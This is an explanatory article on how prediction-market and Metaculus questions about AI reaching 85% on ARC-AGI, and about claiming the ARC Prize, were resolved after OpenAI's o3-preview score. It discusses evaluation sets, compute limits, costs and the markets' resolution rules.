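# How prediction markets on the ARC-AGI benchmark were resolved after OpenAI's o3 score

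## What o3 scored, and what the ARC Prize required

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, under the name ARC, to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Software did badly on it for five years. In June 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest whose largest award, the Grand Prize, was for the first eligible entry to reach 85%. Users of two forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus, wrote questions about when AI would reach that score.

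On 20 December 2024 the ARC Prize organisers announced that o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released, had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI. But o3 was not a contest entry. It was tested on a different set of puzzles from the one that decides the prize, and it used far more computing power than the contest allows. Some forecasting questions were about the score and others were about the prize, so two similar-sounding questions could resolve differently.

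### The puzzles, and who can see them

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a puzzle typically has three example pairs, grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, each cell has one of ten values, and the solver gets two attempts at each answer. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none needs language or factual knowledge, only ideas that small children already have, such as what an object is and how to count. People find the puzzles easy. Two testers who tried the 100 puzzles of the private set scored 97% and 98%.

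There are 1,000 puzzles in all. Of these, 400 are easier ones for training, and the other 600 make up three evaluation sets:

- The public evaluation set has 400 puzzles. Anyone can download them with their solutions, so a language model may have met the answers in its training data.
- The semi-private evaluation set has 100 unpublished puzzles, which the organisers use to test commercial models. To run such a test they have to send the puzzles to the model maker's servers. ARC Prize now requires those companies to keep no data, and concedes that some leakage over time is possible anyway.
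- The private evaluation set has another 100 unpublished puzzles. Only a few trusted people have access to it, and the contest runs entries against it offline.

o3 scored 87.5% on the semi-private set. The Grand Prize depends on the private set.

It is hard to tell how much that difference matters. The organisers meant the evaluation sets to be equally hard but later found evidence that they were not. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists the program that won the first contest, in 2020, at 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private one. The same program had scored about 20% on the private set. These scores suggest that the public puzzles are much easier and that the two hidden sets are roughly alike. But one old program is weak evidence, and its search method has little in common with a language model. Chollet and colleagues warn against comparing scores across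 the sets and say they report state-of-the-art scores only on the private one.

### The contest and the public leaderboard

The organisers ran two tracks in 2024. The main one was a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The other, ARC-AGI-Pub, was a leaderboard for seeing how the big commercial models would do.

| | Kaggle contest | ARC-AGI-Pub |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Private evaluation set | Semi-private set, with the public set as a cross-check |
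| Internet access and commercial models | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Computing | One P100 graphics processor for up to 12 hours, worth about $10 | Up to $10,000 in running costs |
| Code | Winners must publish it | Published alongside the scores |
| Money | $600,000 Grand Prize at 85%, plus smaller prizes | No prizes; up to $2,500 of costs repaid |

The contest limited computing power because a program with enough of it could solve the puzzles by trying huge numbers of candidate rules until one fitted, and the organisers did not want to reward that. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills, so a solution that ignores efficiency does not demonstrate what he set out to measure. The organisers banned internet access to prevent cheating and keep the private puzzles secret.

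No team came close to the Grand Prize in 2024. The contest closed on 10 November, before o3 was announced, with 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but was ineligible because it chose not to publish its code, so first place went to the ARChitects with 53.5% (ARC Prize, 2024).

ARC-AGI-Pub allowed about 1,000 times as much computing, but its top score was almost the same. On 18 December, two days before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a best result of 53.6%, by the programmer Jeremy Berman.

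### Why 85%

When the contest opened, the organisers described its 85% threshold as the average human score on the public evaluation set. A day later ARC Prize (2024) withdrew the claim, because researchers had tested people only on the easier training puzzles. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, a 2024 essay on the contest, traces the number to a 2021 New York University study in which online workers tried 40 of those training puzzles. On average, about 84% of the workers solved each puzzle.

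The organisers had also considered a target of 95% to 100%, since people can solve every puzzle. They kept 85% partly because of the existing research and partly because they thought it was high enough to count the benchmark as solved while leaving some room for flaws in the puzzles. They called the target "somewhat arbitrary". Many forecasting questions later used 85% as their definition of "beaten".

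### The o3 results

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize presented the score during an OpenAI broadcast. Simon Willison, a software developer taking live notes, recorded him announcing "a new state-of-the-art score". ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the organisers tested the model, now known as o3-preview, at two settings chosen by OpenAI. The model produced 6 samples (separate attempts at working out an answer) per puzzle in the high-efficiency run and 1,024 in the low-efficiency run. The costs below are the organisers' current figures.

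| Set | Run | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Total cost | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 puzzles) | High-efficiency | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $26 |
| Semi-private (100 puzzles) | Low-efficiency | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| Public (400 puzzles) | High-efficiency | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 |
| Public (400 puzzles) | Low-efficiency | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 |

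Only the low-efficiency run scored above 85%, which it did on both sets. The organisers said it used 172 times as much compute as the high-efficiency run. The high-efficiency run scored below 85% on both sets but still beat Berman's record by 22 percentage points.

As a rule of thumb, the organisers took a gap of more than ten points between a system's public and semi-private scores as a sign that it had merely learned the public puzzles. The gap for o3-preview was 7.1 points in the high-efficiency run and 4 points in the low-efficiency one, so it passed. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, which exist for that purpose. The organisers had not tested a version without this training and could not say how much of the score came from it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini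 with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that it scored much lower when retested.

o3 had no public price in December 2024, so every dollar figure for its cost is a count of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) multiplied by an assumed price. The organisers have changed the assumed price twice. In March 2025 they switched to the price of o1-pro, a very expensive OpenAI model, and in December 2025 to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

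Three of the four rows in the table match a price of $80 per million tokens, but the high-efficiency run on the public set does not. At that price, its 111 million tokens would cost $8,880, but the table lists $66,772. On the day of the announcement, Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gave the cost of that run as $6,677. The current figure is almost exactly ten times that, so it is probably an uncorrected leftover from the o1-pro revision.

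This affects whether even the 75.7% score was within the rules of ARC-AGI-Pub, which set a $10,000 cost limit. The organisers said in December 2024 that it was, and gave o3 first place on that leaderboard. They were right at the prices of the time. The $6,677 figure works out to about $60 per million tokens, so the semi-private run cost roughly $2,000 and the two sets together about $8,700. At the current price the two sets come to $11,560, or $69,452 if one takes the table as printed, and both totals are over the limit.

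Whether o3's 75.7% result met the cap also depends on what the cap covers. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes it as $10,000 for 500 puzzles across both sets. The current testing policy applies the cap to each semi-private run, and $2,680 is well below it. The organisers have not withdrawn the result, and it seems fair to let it stand, since it met the cap at the prices used at the time of the test.

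The 87.5% run cost about 45 times the cap at the current rate and about 34 times at the original one. In their December 2024 report, the organisers named only the 75.7% run as qualifying for the leaderboard under the budget rules. ARC Prize's official page of 2024 results lists o3 at 75.7% and 82.8%, both below 85%. When the organisers updated their leaderboard in spring 2025, Sherwood News reported that the high-compute result was no longer on the chart, which now showed only systems that had cost less than $10,000 to run.

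### The Grand Prize stays open

ARC Prize did not treat the o3 score as a claim on the Grand Prize. In its report that day, it promised to keep the competition going "until a high-efficiency, open-source solution scoring 85% is created".

In June 2024, a day after the launch, ARC Prize had already said that if someone beat the benchmark privately, the prize would continue until somebody reproduced the work in the open. Under that wording, an AI could beat ARC-AGI while the prize went unclaimed, which is more or less what happened with o3.

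o3-preview failed nearly every condition of the contest. Entries had closed six weeks earlier. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI did not publish it, and it never faced the private set. Cost ruled it out as well. At the current price even the high-efficiency run used $2,680 of computing on 100 puzzles, against about $10 for a Kaggle entry, and that run scored below 85% anyway.

The organisers conceded that ARC-AGI-1 was becoming less useful as a test. They cited o3's score and the fact that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could now reach 81% on the private set. For 2025 they moved the Grand Prize to a harder set of puzzles, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the prize went unclaimed again that year.

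### How a question ends on Manifold and on Metaculus

Manifold users trade in mana (Ṁ), a play currency they cannot turn into cash. Any user can create a market. Traders buy YES or NO shares, and the price of a YES share is the market's estimate of the probability of a YES outcome. When the market resolves, each correct share pays Ṁ1 and each wrong one pays nothing.

Suppose a trader buys 100 YES shares at 49%. The shares cost Ṁ49, ignoring the small price rise that the purchase causes.

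| Outcome | The trader receives | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| YES | Ṁ100 | +Ṁ51 |
| NO | Ṁ0 | −Ṁ49 |
| N/A (cancelled) | Ṁ49 | Ṁ0 |

Cancellation also reverses earlier gains. A trader who bought at 49% and sold at 90% would have to give the profit back.

The person who wrote the question normally decides among these outcomes. Manifold's FAQ lets creators use their own judgement, and moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional circumstances. A creator can also resolve a market to a percentage, given a good reason. Under the current rules, only moderators and staff can cancel a market by resolving it N/A, even if its creator decides the question was badly worded.

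In its *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects creators to clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have made unworkable, and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets. People can still easily disagree about how a market should resolve when its title uses the word "beaten" and its description mentions a prize. In the example above, the trader's payout differs by Ṁ100 depending on how the creator reads one phrase.

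Metaculus forecasters state a probability, or a range of dates for a "when" question, and earn points according to how well the forecast matched the outcome. The site has no shares or currency. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and Metaculus's question-writing guidelines rule out letting authors resolve their own questions.

Metaculus administrators also keep closer to the text. The Metaculus FAQ compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and says the site will follow the written words whenever possible, because forecasters agreed to be scored on them. Administrators resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. The site does not score forecasts in either case.

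## Questions that asked whether an AI had reached 85%

Three forecasting questions were about the 85% score rather than winning the prize. Two were on Metaculus and had nearly identical titles. Metaculus resolved one to the day of the o3 announcement, but the other was still open in November 2025. The third was a Manifold market on the public evaluation set. It resolved NO for its first deadline, 1 January 2025, although o3 had scored 91.5% on that set twelve days earlier.

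### Two Metaculus questions with almost the same title

Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, whose full title also names ARC, opened on 24 July 2024. Only four people made forecasts. Their median date was 8 July 2026, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from June 2025 to March 2028. Metaculus resolved the question to 20 December 2024, which leaves little doubt that the administrators counted o3. That date was about eighteen months before the median and six months before the early end of the range. The question was not scheduled to close until the last day of 2199, so no deadline forced the administrators to decide.

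Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) opened on 1 October 2024 and drew 19 forecasters and 11 comments. It was due to close in 2030. In November 2025, eleven months after o3's score, it was still open, with an estimated date of 18 June 2026.

Archived copies of the two questions include the titles, dates and forecasts, but not the resolution criteria or the text of the 11 comments, so it is unclear why Metaculus treated them differently. The later question may have had narrower criteria, such as a computing limit or a requirement to use the private set. Or the administrators may not have got round to resolving it, since leaving a question open doesn't mean they had decided that no AI had reached 85%.

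The forecast is weak evidence about whether o3 met the question's criteria. Forecasters who thought it did would have moved nearly all their probability to December 2024, which evidently hadn't happened by November 2025. But the forecast date of 18 June 2026 is within three weeks of the median on the July question, so the estimate could consist largely of old forecasts that nobody had updated. It seems somewhat more likely that the criteria were too narrow for o3 to count, because the page had 11 comments and somebody would probably have asked for a resolution if o3 had qualified.

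### Ryan Greenblatt's market

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the Manifold question *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*. It has four deadlines, at the start of 2025, 2026, 2028 and 2030, and each resolves separately. Greenblatt's description covers several points that the Metaculus titles omit.

| | Metaculus, July 2024 | Metaculus, October 2024 | Greenblatt's market |
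|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Title names ARC but no particular set | Title names ARC but no particular set | Public evaluation set |
| Computing limit | None in the title | None in the title | "Roughly in line" with $10,000 |
| Unreleased models | Not in the title | Not in the title | Count from the day someone first reports the method; unclear how to treat a model with no known price |
| Overfitting | Not in the title | Not in the title | Excludes solutions that look heavily overfit, judging by the semi-private set |
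| Participants | 4 | 19 | 66 by October 2025 |
| Outcome | 20 December 2024 | Open in November 2025 | NO for 1 January 2025 |

The public set has 400 puzzles, so 85% means solving 340. In its high-efficiency run, o3 scored 82.8%, or about 331 puzzles, at a published cost of $6,677. That was within Greenblatt's budget but about nine puzzles short. The low-efficiency run scored 91.5% but used 9.5 billion tokens, which would cost about $570,000 at the price the organisers assumed in December 2024 and $760,000 at the price they use now. Both figures are more than 50 times the budget.

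The price of o3 was uncertain, but not by nearly enough for its 91.5% score to count. A trader holding YES shares could have cited the description, where Greenblatt wrote that it was "unclear how this should resolve" for private models without a known price, which included o3. But 9.5 billion tokens would fit into $10,000 only at a price of about $1.05 per million. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) listed the standard version of GPT‑5.2 at $14 per million output tokens, and at that rate the run would still have cost $133,000.

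NO was the right answer, although there is a better argument for YES based on the gap between the two runs. The organisers tested o3 at 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle, with nothing in between. If the score rose by the same amount with each doubling of the samples, o3 would have reached 85% at about 22 samples, for roughly $20,000 to $25,000 at the original price. This crude estimate from two data points suggests that o3 was over the cost limit by a factor of two or three, not 50, which a generous reader might call "roughly in line". But nobody ran o3 at that setting. Greenblatt had tied the outcome to the date when someone first reported a method, and neither reported result was both above 85% and anywhere near $10,000.

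The traders seem to have agreed, and nobody in the surviving comments argued for YES. One trader sold Ṁ477 of YES shares in the question with the 2025 deadline at about the time of the announcement and commented, "wow, 83% on public with high efficiency. So close". The same trader admitted to trading too fast, before reading the fine print. Around March 2025, another user told Greenblatt that the question should probably resolve NO because o3 had passed 85% but at well above the permitted cost. It had resolved NO by June.

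### The case for counting o3

The July Metaculus question is the one where o3 did count. Going by its title alone, the argument is short: o3 scored 87.5% on ARC, so an AI had achieved at least 85% on ARC. It depends on four premises:

1. A score on the semi-private set is a score on ARC.
2. If a question states no computing limit, there isn't one.
3. A system that the public cannot use still counts as "an AI".
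4. Training on the public training puzzles does not disqualify a system.

Just after the announcement, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who has worked on a related benchmark called ConceptARC, published a commentary titled *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* She was writing about whether o3 reasons abstractly, not about how a market should resolve, but several of her doubts bear directly on these premises.

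### Whether the semi-private set is "ARC"

Mitchell thinks 100 puzzles are too few to support strong conclusions. o3's score of 87.5% was only two and a half puzzles above the 85% threshold, and the standard error on 100 puzzles is about 3.3 percentage points. On a fresh set of 100 puzzles of the same difficulty, o3 would score below 85% roughly one time in five. Its score on the semi-private set therefore does not establish that it would have passed on the private one.

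That doesn't matter here, because the title is about achieving a score, which o3 did, and not about its underlying ability. o3 also scored 91.5% on the 400 public puzzles. That is too far above 85% to be luck, although leaked answers are a bigger worry with public puzzles.

Insisting on the private set would also have an odd consequence. As Mitchell notes, o3 could not take that offline test at all. A question about whether "an AI" could reach 85% would turn into a question about contest entries, and no commercial model could ever settle it, however good it was. Forecasters who want the private set can name it, as Jacob Pfau did in Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*

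### Whether an unstated computing limit applies

Here the sceptics' view fits the spirit of the benchmark better. Chollet's emphasis on efficiency was part of what attracted Mitchell to ARC. As she understands it, o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times independently and returned its most common answer. She wrote on Bluesky that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute defeats the original purpose".

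She later decided that "brute force" was not quite the right term, because a brute-force program tries every possibility, whereas a trained model guided each of o3's attempts. That is closer to what computer scientists call heuristic search. Outsiders knew little more about how o3 worked. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, with a second model judging them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought this was misguided and that o3 might be a single language model producing text in the ordinary way.

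ARC Prize denied that the result came from brute force alone, but acknowledged that it was expensive. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle, while o3's low-efficiency run cost $4,560 per puzzle.

This objection is a good reason to write a computing limit into a question, but a poor reason to infer one that isn't in the text, especially on Metaculus, where administrators promise to follow the written text. Greenblatt's market is evidence that forecasters knew how to add a limit when they wanted one. The objection would carry more weight on Manifold, where creators have more freedom to resolve questions by what they meant.

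### Whether an unreleased system counts

In December 2024 nobody outside OpenAI could use o3, and the model the company later released under that name did much worse. When ARC Prize tested it on the same semi-private puzzles in April 2025, it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, compared with 75.7% for the cheaper of the two December runs. Seven answers were missing from the medium run and counted as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%.

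At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That figure isn't comparable to the December result because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier, and ARC Prize warned against reporting it as a score. Counting the missing answers as wrong, as the leaderboard does, gives a score of about 30%.

OpenAI says the o3 it released was a different model from the one behind the December score. The released o3 had less computing available for each answer, could handle images as well as text, and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also not trained it directly on ARC puzzles. Any of these changes could have lowered the score without anything being wrong with the December result, though the retest cannot separate their effects.

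None of them casts doubt on the original measurement, which the organisers made themselves on unpublished puzzles. The retest is better evidence that, in April 2025, a member of the public still could not get 85% on ARC-AGI-1 with the version of o3 then on sale.

This premise depends on whether "achieve" means that a system has done something once, under observation, or that others can get it to do the same. The first reading is more natural for a question about when an event will happen. Greenblatt chose it explicitly. His market would use the date of the first report, even if the lack of public access delayed a formal submission until much later.

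### Whether training on ARC puzzles disqualifies a system

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, or 300 of the 400. In its April report, ARC Prize described this as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would be far more serious because the full dataset includes the evaluation puzzles. But ARC Prize's December report and Mitchell both specify the training set, so the April wording is probably imprecise.

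Mitchell sees even the training set as a problem, because she thinks ARC was founded on the assumption that a solver should need little or no practice on this type of puzzle. She cites a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed. It had apparently learned particular patterns of pixels rather than a general idea of a paddle or a ball. She wanted to see whether o3 could handle variations on the puzzles it solved, and the same concepts in other settings.

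These doubts about what the score means are fair, but they don't change the score. The organisers published the training puzzles for people to train on. Mitchell also points out that the best 2024 contest entries were trained extensively on enlarged sets of ARC puzzles, and nobody proposed to disqualify them. A rule that excluded o3 for training on ARC puzzles would have excluded those entries too.

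The problem has since grown. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that it believed newer models were overfitting ARC-AGI-1, intentionally or not, because the public and hidden puzzles are so similar. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC numbering for colours, although the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The organisers could not tell how much this familiarity helped. If training on ARC material disqualified a model, most leading models would probably be ineligible by now, and the question might never resolve.

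On the title alone, then, Metaculus was right to resolve the July question to 20 December 2024.

### When a model passed 85% within the budget

It took almost another year for a model to match o3's score at an affordable price. The first to do so was apparently Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), it scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at a presumed cost of $44.26 per puzzle. That comes to $4,426 for the 100 semi-private puzzles and would be $22,130 for 500 puzzles, so whether the model met the old $10,000 cap depends on whether the cap covers one set or both.

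The result was also provisional. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes "preview" results as unofficial and possibly based on incomplete testing, and notes that some costs are estimated from the price of Gemini 3 Pro, a related model.

GPT-5.2 Pro's score removed the doubt on 11 December 2025. *GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) quotes ARC Prize's announcement that it had verified a score of 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. At that rate, the full 500 puzzles would cost $5,820, well within the cap on either reading. ARC Prize said the model was about 390 times as efficient as o3. OpenAI reported that a cheaper version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, had also passed 85%, scoring 86.2%.

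GPT-5.2 Pro's verified score should have been enough for a YES on Greenblatt's second deadline, 1 January 2026. His market is about the public set and the verified score is from the semi-private set, but this difference is a small obstacle. Running GPT-5.2 Pro on all 400 public puzzles would cost about $4,660, and o3 scored higher on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones in both of its runs.

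A comment on the market from around October 2024, evidently by Greenblatt, supports the same conclusion. The commenter promised to accept an 85% result from the main prize track, even without a submission to ARC-AGI-Pub, unless there was a clear reason to think the result would not transfer. The same reasoning applies to a semi-private score.

His rule against overfitting would not have excluded GPT-5.2 Pro either, because the model had earned its score on unpublished puzzles. The rule was aimed at systems that do well only on published ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that a recent batch of high scores applied only to public puzzles and that, according to the AI company Poetiq, many language models do significantly worse on the semi-private ones.

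There is no record of how the question with the 2026 deadline resolved. The last archived copy of the market dates from late October 2025, before either of these scores. Manifold traders then put the chance of YES at 82%, down from 91% in June. The same page links to a market where traders gave a 12% chance that anyone would claim the Grand Prize for the original puzzles by the end of 2025.

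## Questions that asked whether the Grand Prize had been claimed

Claiming the Grand Prize takes longer than scoring 85% and depends on more people. A team has to enter the contest, solve 85% of the private evaluation set within the computing limit and publish its code, and then the organisers have to make the award. MindsAI, the top scorer of 2024, did not publish its code, so it would have won no prize even with a score of 90%.

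The steps also happen at different times. In the 2025 contest, entries closed on 3 November and the organisers named the winners on 5 December. According to ARC Prize (2025), teams had to publish their solutions before seeing their final scores, up to five teams scoring above 85% would share the Grand Prize, and the organisers had sole discretion over all awards. The outcome of a market on the prize therefore depends partly on what entrants and organisers choose to do.

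### Jacob Pfau's markets

Manifold user Jacob Pfau created two markets on whether anyone would claim the Grand Prize, one by the end of 2024 and the other by the end of 2025. The archived copies do not show how either resolved.

There is little doubt that the 2024 market should have resolved NO. ARC Prize gave teams until 24 November to publish their code and said it would name the winners on 6 December (*2024 Code Submissions Closed*, 2024). In its announcement of the winners, ARC Prize (2024) confirmed that the Grand Prize "went unclaimed". OpenAI presented o3 two weeks later, so even an open-source o3 would have come too late.

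The 2025 market is harder because its title and text describe different events. The title was about claiming the prize. The text linked to the contest page but gave a single condition: ">=85% performance on Chollet's abstraction and reasoning corpus, private set". It did not require a contest entry, compliance with the computing limit, published code or the award itself. Pfau added that the bar would "remain >=85% performance" even if the organisers changed the prize's requirements in 2025.

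| How to read the 2025 market | What YES requires | Does o3-preview count? |
|---|---|---|
| By its title | Somebody wins the Grand Prize | No, it was not a contest entry |
| By its text | Any system scores 85% on the private set | No, nobody ran it on that set |
| By its text, with "private" meaning any hidden puzzles | Any system scores 85% on the private or semi-private set | Yes, it scored 87.5% |

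So o3 counts only if "private set" is a loose description and not the name of a specific set. There is some support for that reading, since ARC Prize's own report on o3 described the semi-private set as "100 private tasks". The score, from December 2024, also falls within the deadline. A trader had asked Pfau whether he meant "by" or "in" 2025, and what would happen if somebody claimed the prize in 2024, and Pfau corrected the wording to "by end of 2025".

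The loose reading is still poor. "Private" and "semi-private" were the organisers' names for two different sets, and the market linked to the contest that used the private one. The traders also seem to have understood before o3 that commercial models were not allowed. One comment on the Manifold page pointed out that the prize did not allow closed-source models to do the task itself, though a team could train an open model on a closed one's output. Another, evidently by Ryan Greenblatt, advertised his own market as a version that "allows for closed source LLMs" (large language models). He would have had no reason to write that version if Pfau's already allowed them.

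The surviving comments all predate o3, so it is not known whether anyone asked Pfau to count it. By February 2025 the market had a new title, which specified the Grand Prize "(v1, 2024 dataset)". The archived copies don't explain the change. The new title made clear which puzzles the question was about, but not whether a score alone was enough, since the question was still whether somebody had *claimed* the prize.

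### What the prices suggest about o3

Without comments, the price is the best evidence of what traders thought. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* is a useful comparison because it had the same deadline and depended on the award itself.

| Date of the archived copy | Pfau's 2025 market | "Before January 2026" market |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2024 | 49% | Not shown |
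| February 2025 | 32% | 22% |
| 12 March 2025 | 29% | 12% |
| May 2025 | 5% | 2% |
| September 2025 | 9% | 8% |
| Late October 2025 | 12% | Not shown |
| November 2025 | 10% | 9% |

Most of these figures come from lists of related questions on other pages, including Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* and *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*. Each date is when the page was saved, and the prices can be older. One Manifold page saved in February 2026 still listed Pfau's market as open at 7%, weeks after the market's deadline, and most of the other prices on that page match a copy from May 2025. The small movements in the table may therefore mean nothing, and the order of the autumn prices is uncertain.

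The 49% price almost certainly dates from the last few weeks before OpenAI announced o3, because the comments beside it discuss a November 2024 paper and do not mention o3.

If traders had expected Pfau to count o3, the price would have risen towards 100% after 20 December. In February, anyone who thought he would count it could have bought 100 YES shares for about Ṁ32 and expected Ṁ100 back. Other traders would probably have noticed such a bargain, since the market had 202 traders and a volume of Ṁ370,000 by mid-December.

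The 32% price also included every other route to YES, such as an ordinary contest win. Traders in a separate market put the chance of an award by the same deadline at 22%, which leaves roughly ten percentage points for everything else. Some of that may have been a bet on a generous reading of Pfau's text, or on an open-source system reaching 85% on the old puzzles after the prize had moved to new ones. The comparison is rough because the two markets had different traders, but the numbers suggest that few traders believed o3 had already settled the question.

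The fall itself is odder, because o3 had shown that a machine could solve the puzzles, which should have encouraged people trying to do it cheaply. The price probably fell because the same ARC Prize report said that a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, would launch alongside the 2025 contest. Traders had to consider that nobody would get another chance at the old puzzles. But without a price from the days around the announcement, there is no way to separate the effects of the two pieces of news.

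### The contest moves to new puzzles

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, and the new contest opened two days later. Under its rules, ARC-AGI-2 "replaces ARC-AGI-1 task sets". The organisers doubled the computing allowance to about $50 per entry and raised the Grand Prize to $700,000.

The 2024 contest had closed in November and the 2025 one used different puzzles, so no official contest in 2025 used the puzzles that Pfau's market was about. Going by the market's title, YES required someone to win a prize that was no longer on offer. The market's text still allowed YES, but only if the organisers agreed to run a system on the old private set outside the contest.

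An ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries had already reached 81% on the old private set, only four puzzles short of Pfau's 85% threshold. It arguably came closer than o3 to meeting the written condition, because its score was on the right set and the condition did not require a single entry to reach 85%.

Traders who held YES shares had some reason to feel unfairly treated. A hundred shares bought at 49% in December were worth about Ṁ5 in May. The price was still 29% on 12 March, and most of the fall came after that. These traders had bet on AI progress and were losing because the organisers had changed the test. That is an argument for cancelling the market and returning everyone's mana.

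It is not a very strong one. Pfau's text had warned that the prize's requirements might change and that the question would not change with them. The traders also knew about the risk. Before o3, one user commented that it would be "really unfair" for the organisers to switch to a harder set after people had worked on solutions, unless the fine print had warned them. The price of 49% presumably reflected some of this risk.

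The warning was less clear about what would stay fixed. "The bar" could mean only the 85% figure, in which case a Grand Prize won on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 would have counted. The "(v1, 2024 dataset)" label ruled that out. Nobody won on either set, so NO was the right outcome for Pfau's market whichever set it covered.

### The market that followed the prize

The "before January 2026" market did the opposite. It was already trading in February 2025, but its later description mentions the launch of ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March, so somebody must have rewritten the description. The original probably resembled the January 2027 market's February description, which mentioned only a goal of "85% accuracy on the benchmark".

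Under the new text, the Grand Prize would count as claimed only if the organisers announced and awarded part of it before 1 January 2026, for a score of at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. If the organisers changed the test or the threshold again, the question would depend on the first binding commitment to pay "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize". Unlike Pfau's market, which was tied to a set of puzzles, this question was tied to whatever the organisers called the Grand Prize.

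That was a reasonable choice for a market whose title mentions the prize but no particular puzzles, though it was less welcome to anyone who had bought YES with the old puzzles in mind. One trader asked whether the money now depended on passing 85% on the second version, and added, "If so that's crap!" Another, Andrew McKnight, pointed out that the market was set to close at the end of 2024 rather than 2025. The creator replied that this was deliberate, because it would be better for people to predict a year ahead. The closing date must have changed later, since the market was still open in autumn 2025.

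The rewritten text also mistakenly gave the Grand Prize as $1 million, which was the total for all the 2025 awards, and said that paying "any portion" of it would count. A trader could have argued that the $50,000 for the top-scoring entries was such a portion, but the separate requirement of 85% accuracy rules out that reading.

The Grand Prize stayed unclaimed because no entry came near 85%. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that 1,455 teams had submitted 15,154 entries, and that the best had scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, at $0.20 per puzzle. The "before January 2026" market should therefore have resolved NO, but the last archived copy is from November 2025, when the market was still open at 9%.

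A related Manifold market, *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, resolved NO on 5 December, the day ARC Prize published the results. Its title had earlier included "Top Score", and one trader, bens, had wondered whether a commercial model could settle it. Another trader, Bayesian, answered that the market depended on the prize, which went to an open-source entry with about $50 of computing. Bens accepted this explanation.

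The prize was awarded a year later. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that four teams had scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set in results published on 4 December 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) described Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

That should mean YES for the January 2027 market, which Manifold traders had priced at 45% in June 2026. Its text had been rewritten in the same way, and its criteria would have conflicted if the winning score had been lower. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), a March 2026 version of the contest rules, guaranteed the year's grand prize to the top score because this was the last contest on those puzzles. If the best entry had scored 70%, the market would have resolved YES under the clause about paying out the prize but NO under the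 85% rule.

### Whether a system like o3 is an "LLM"

A smaller Manifold market, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by an LLM?*, depends on what kind of system wins the prize, not when. It stays open until the organisers award the Grand Prize or end the contest, so neither o3's score nor the unclaimed prizes of 2024 and 2025 could resolve it. But its definition of an LLM raises the question of what kind of system o3 was.

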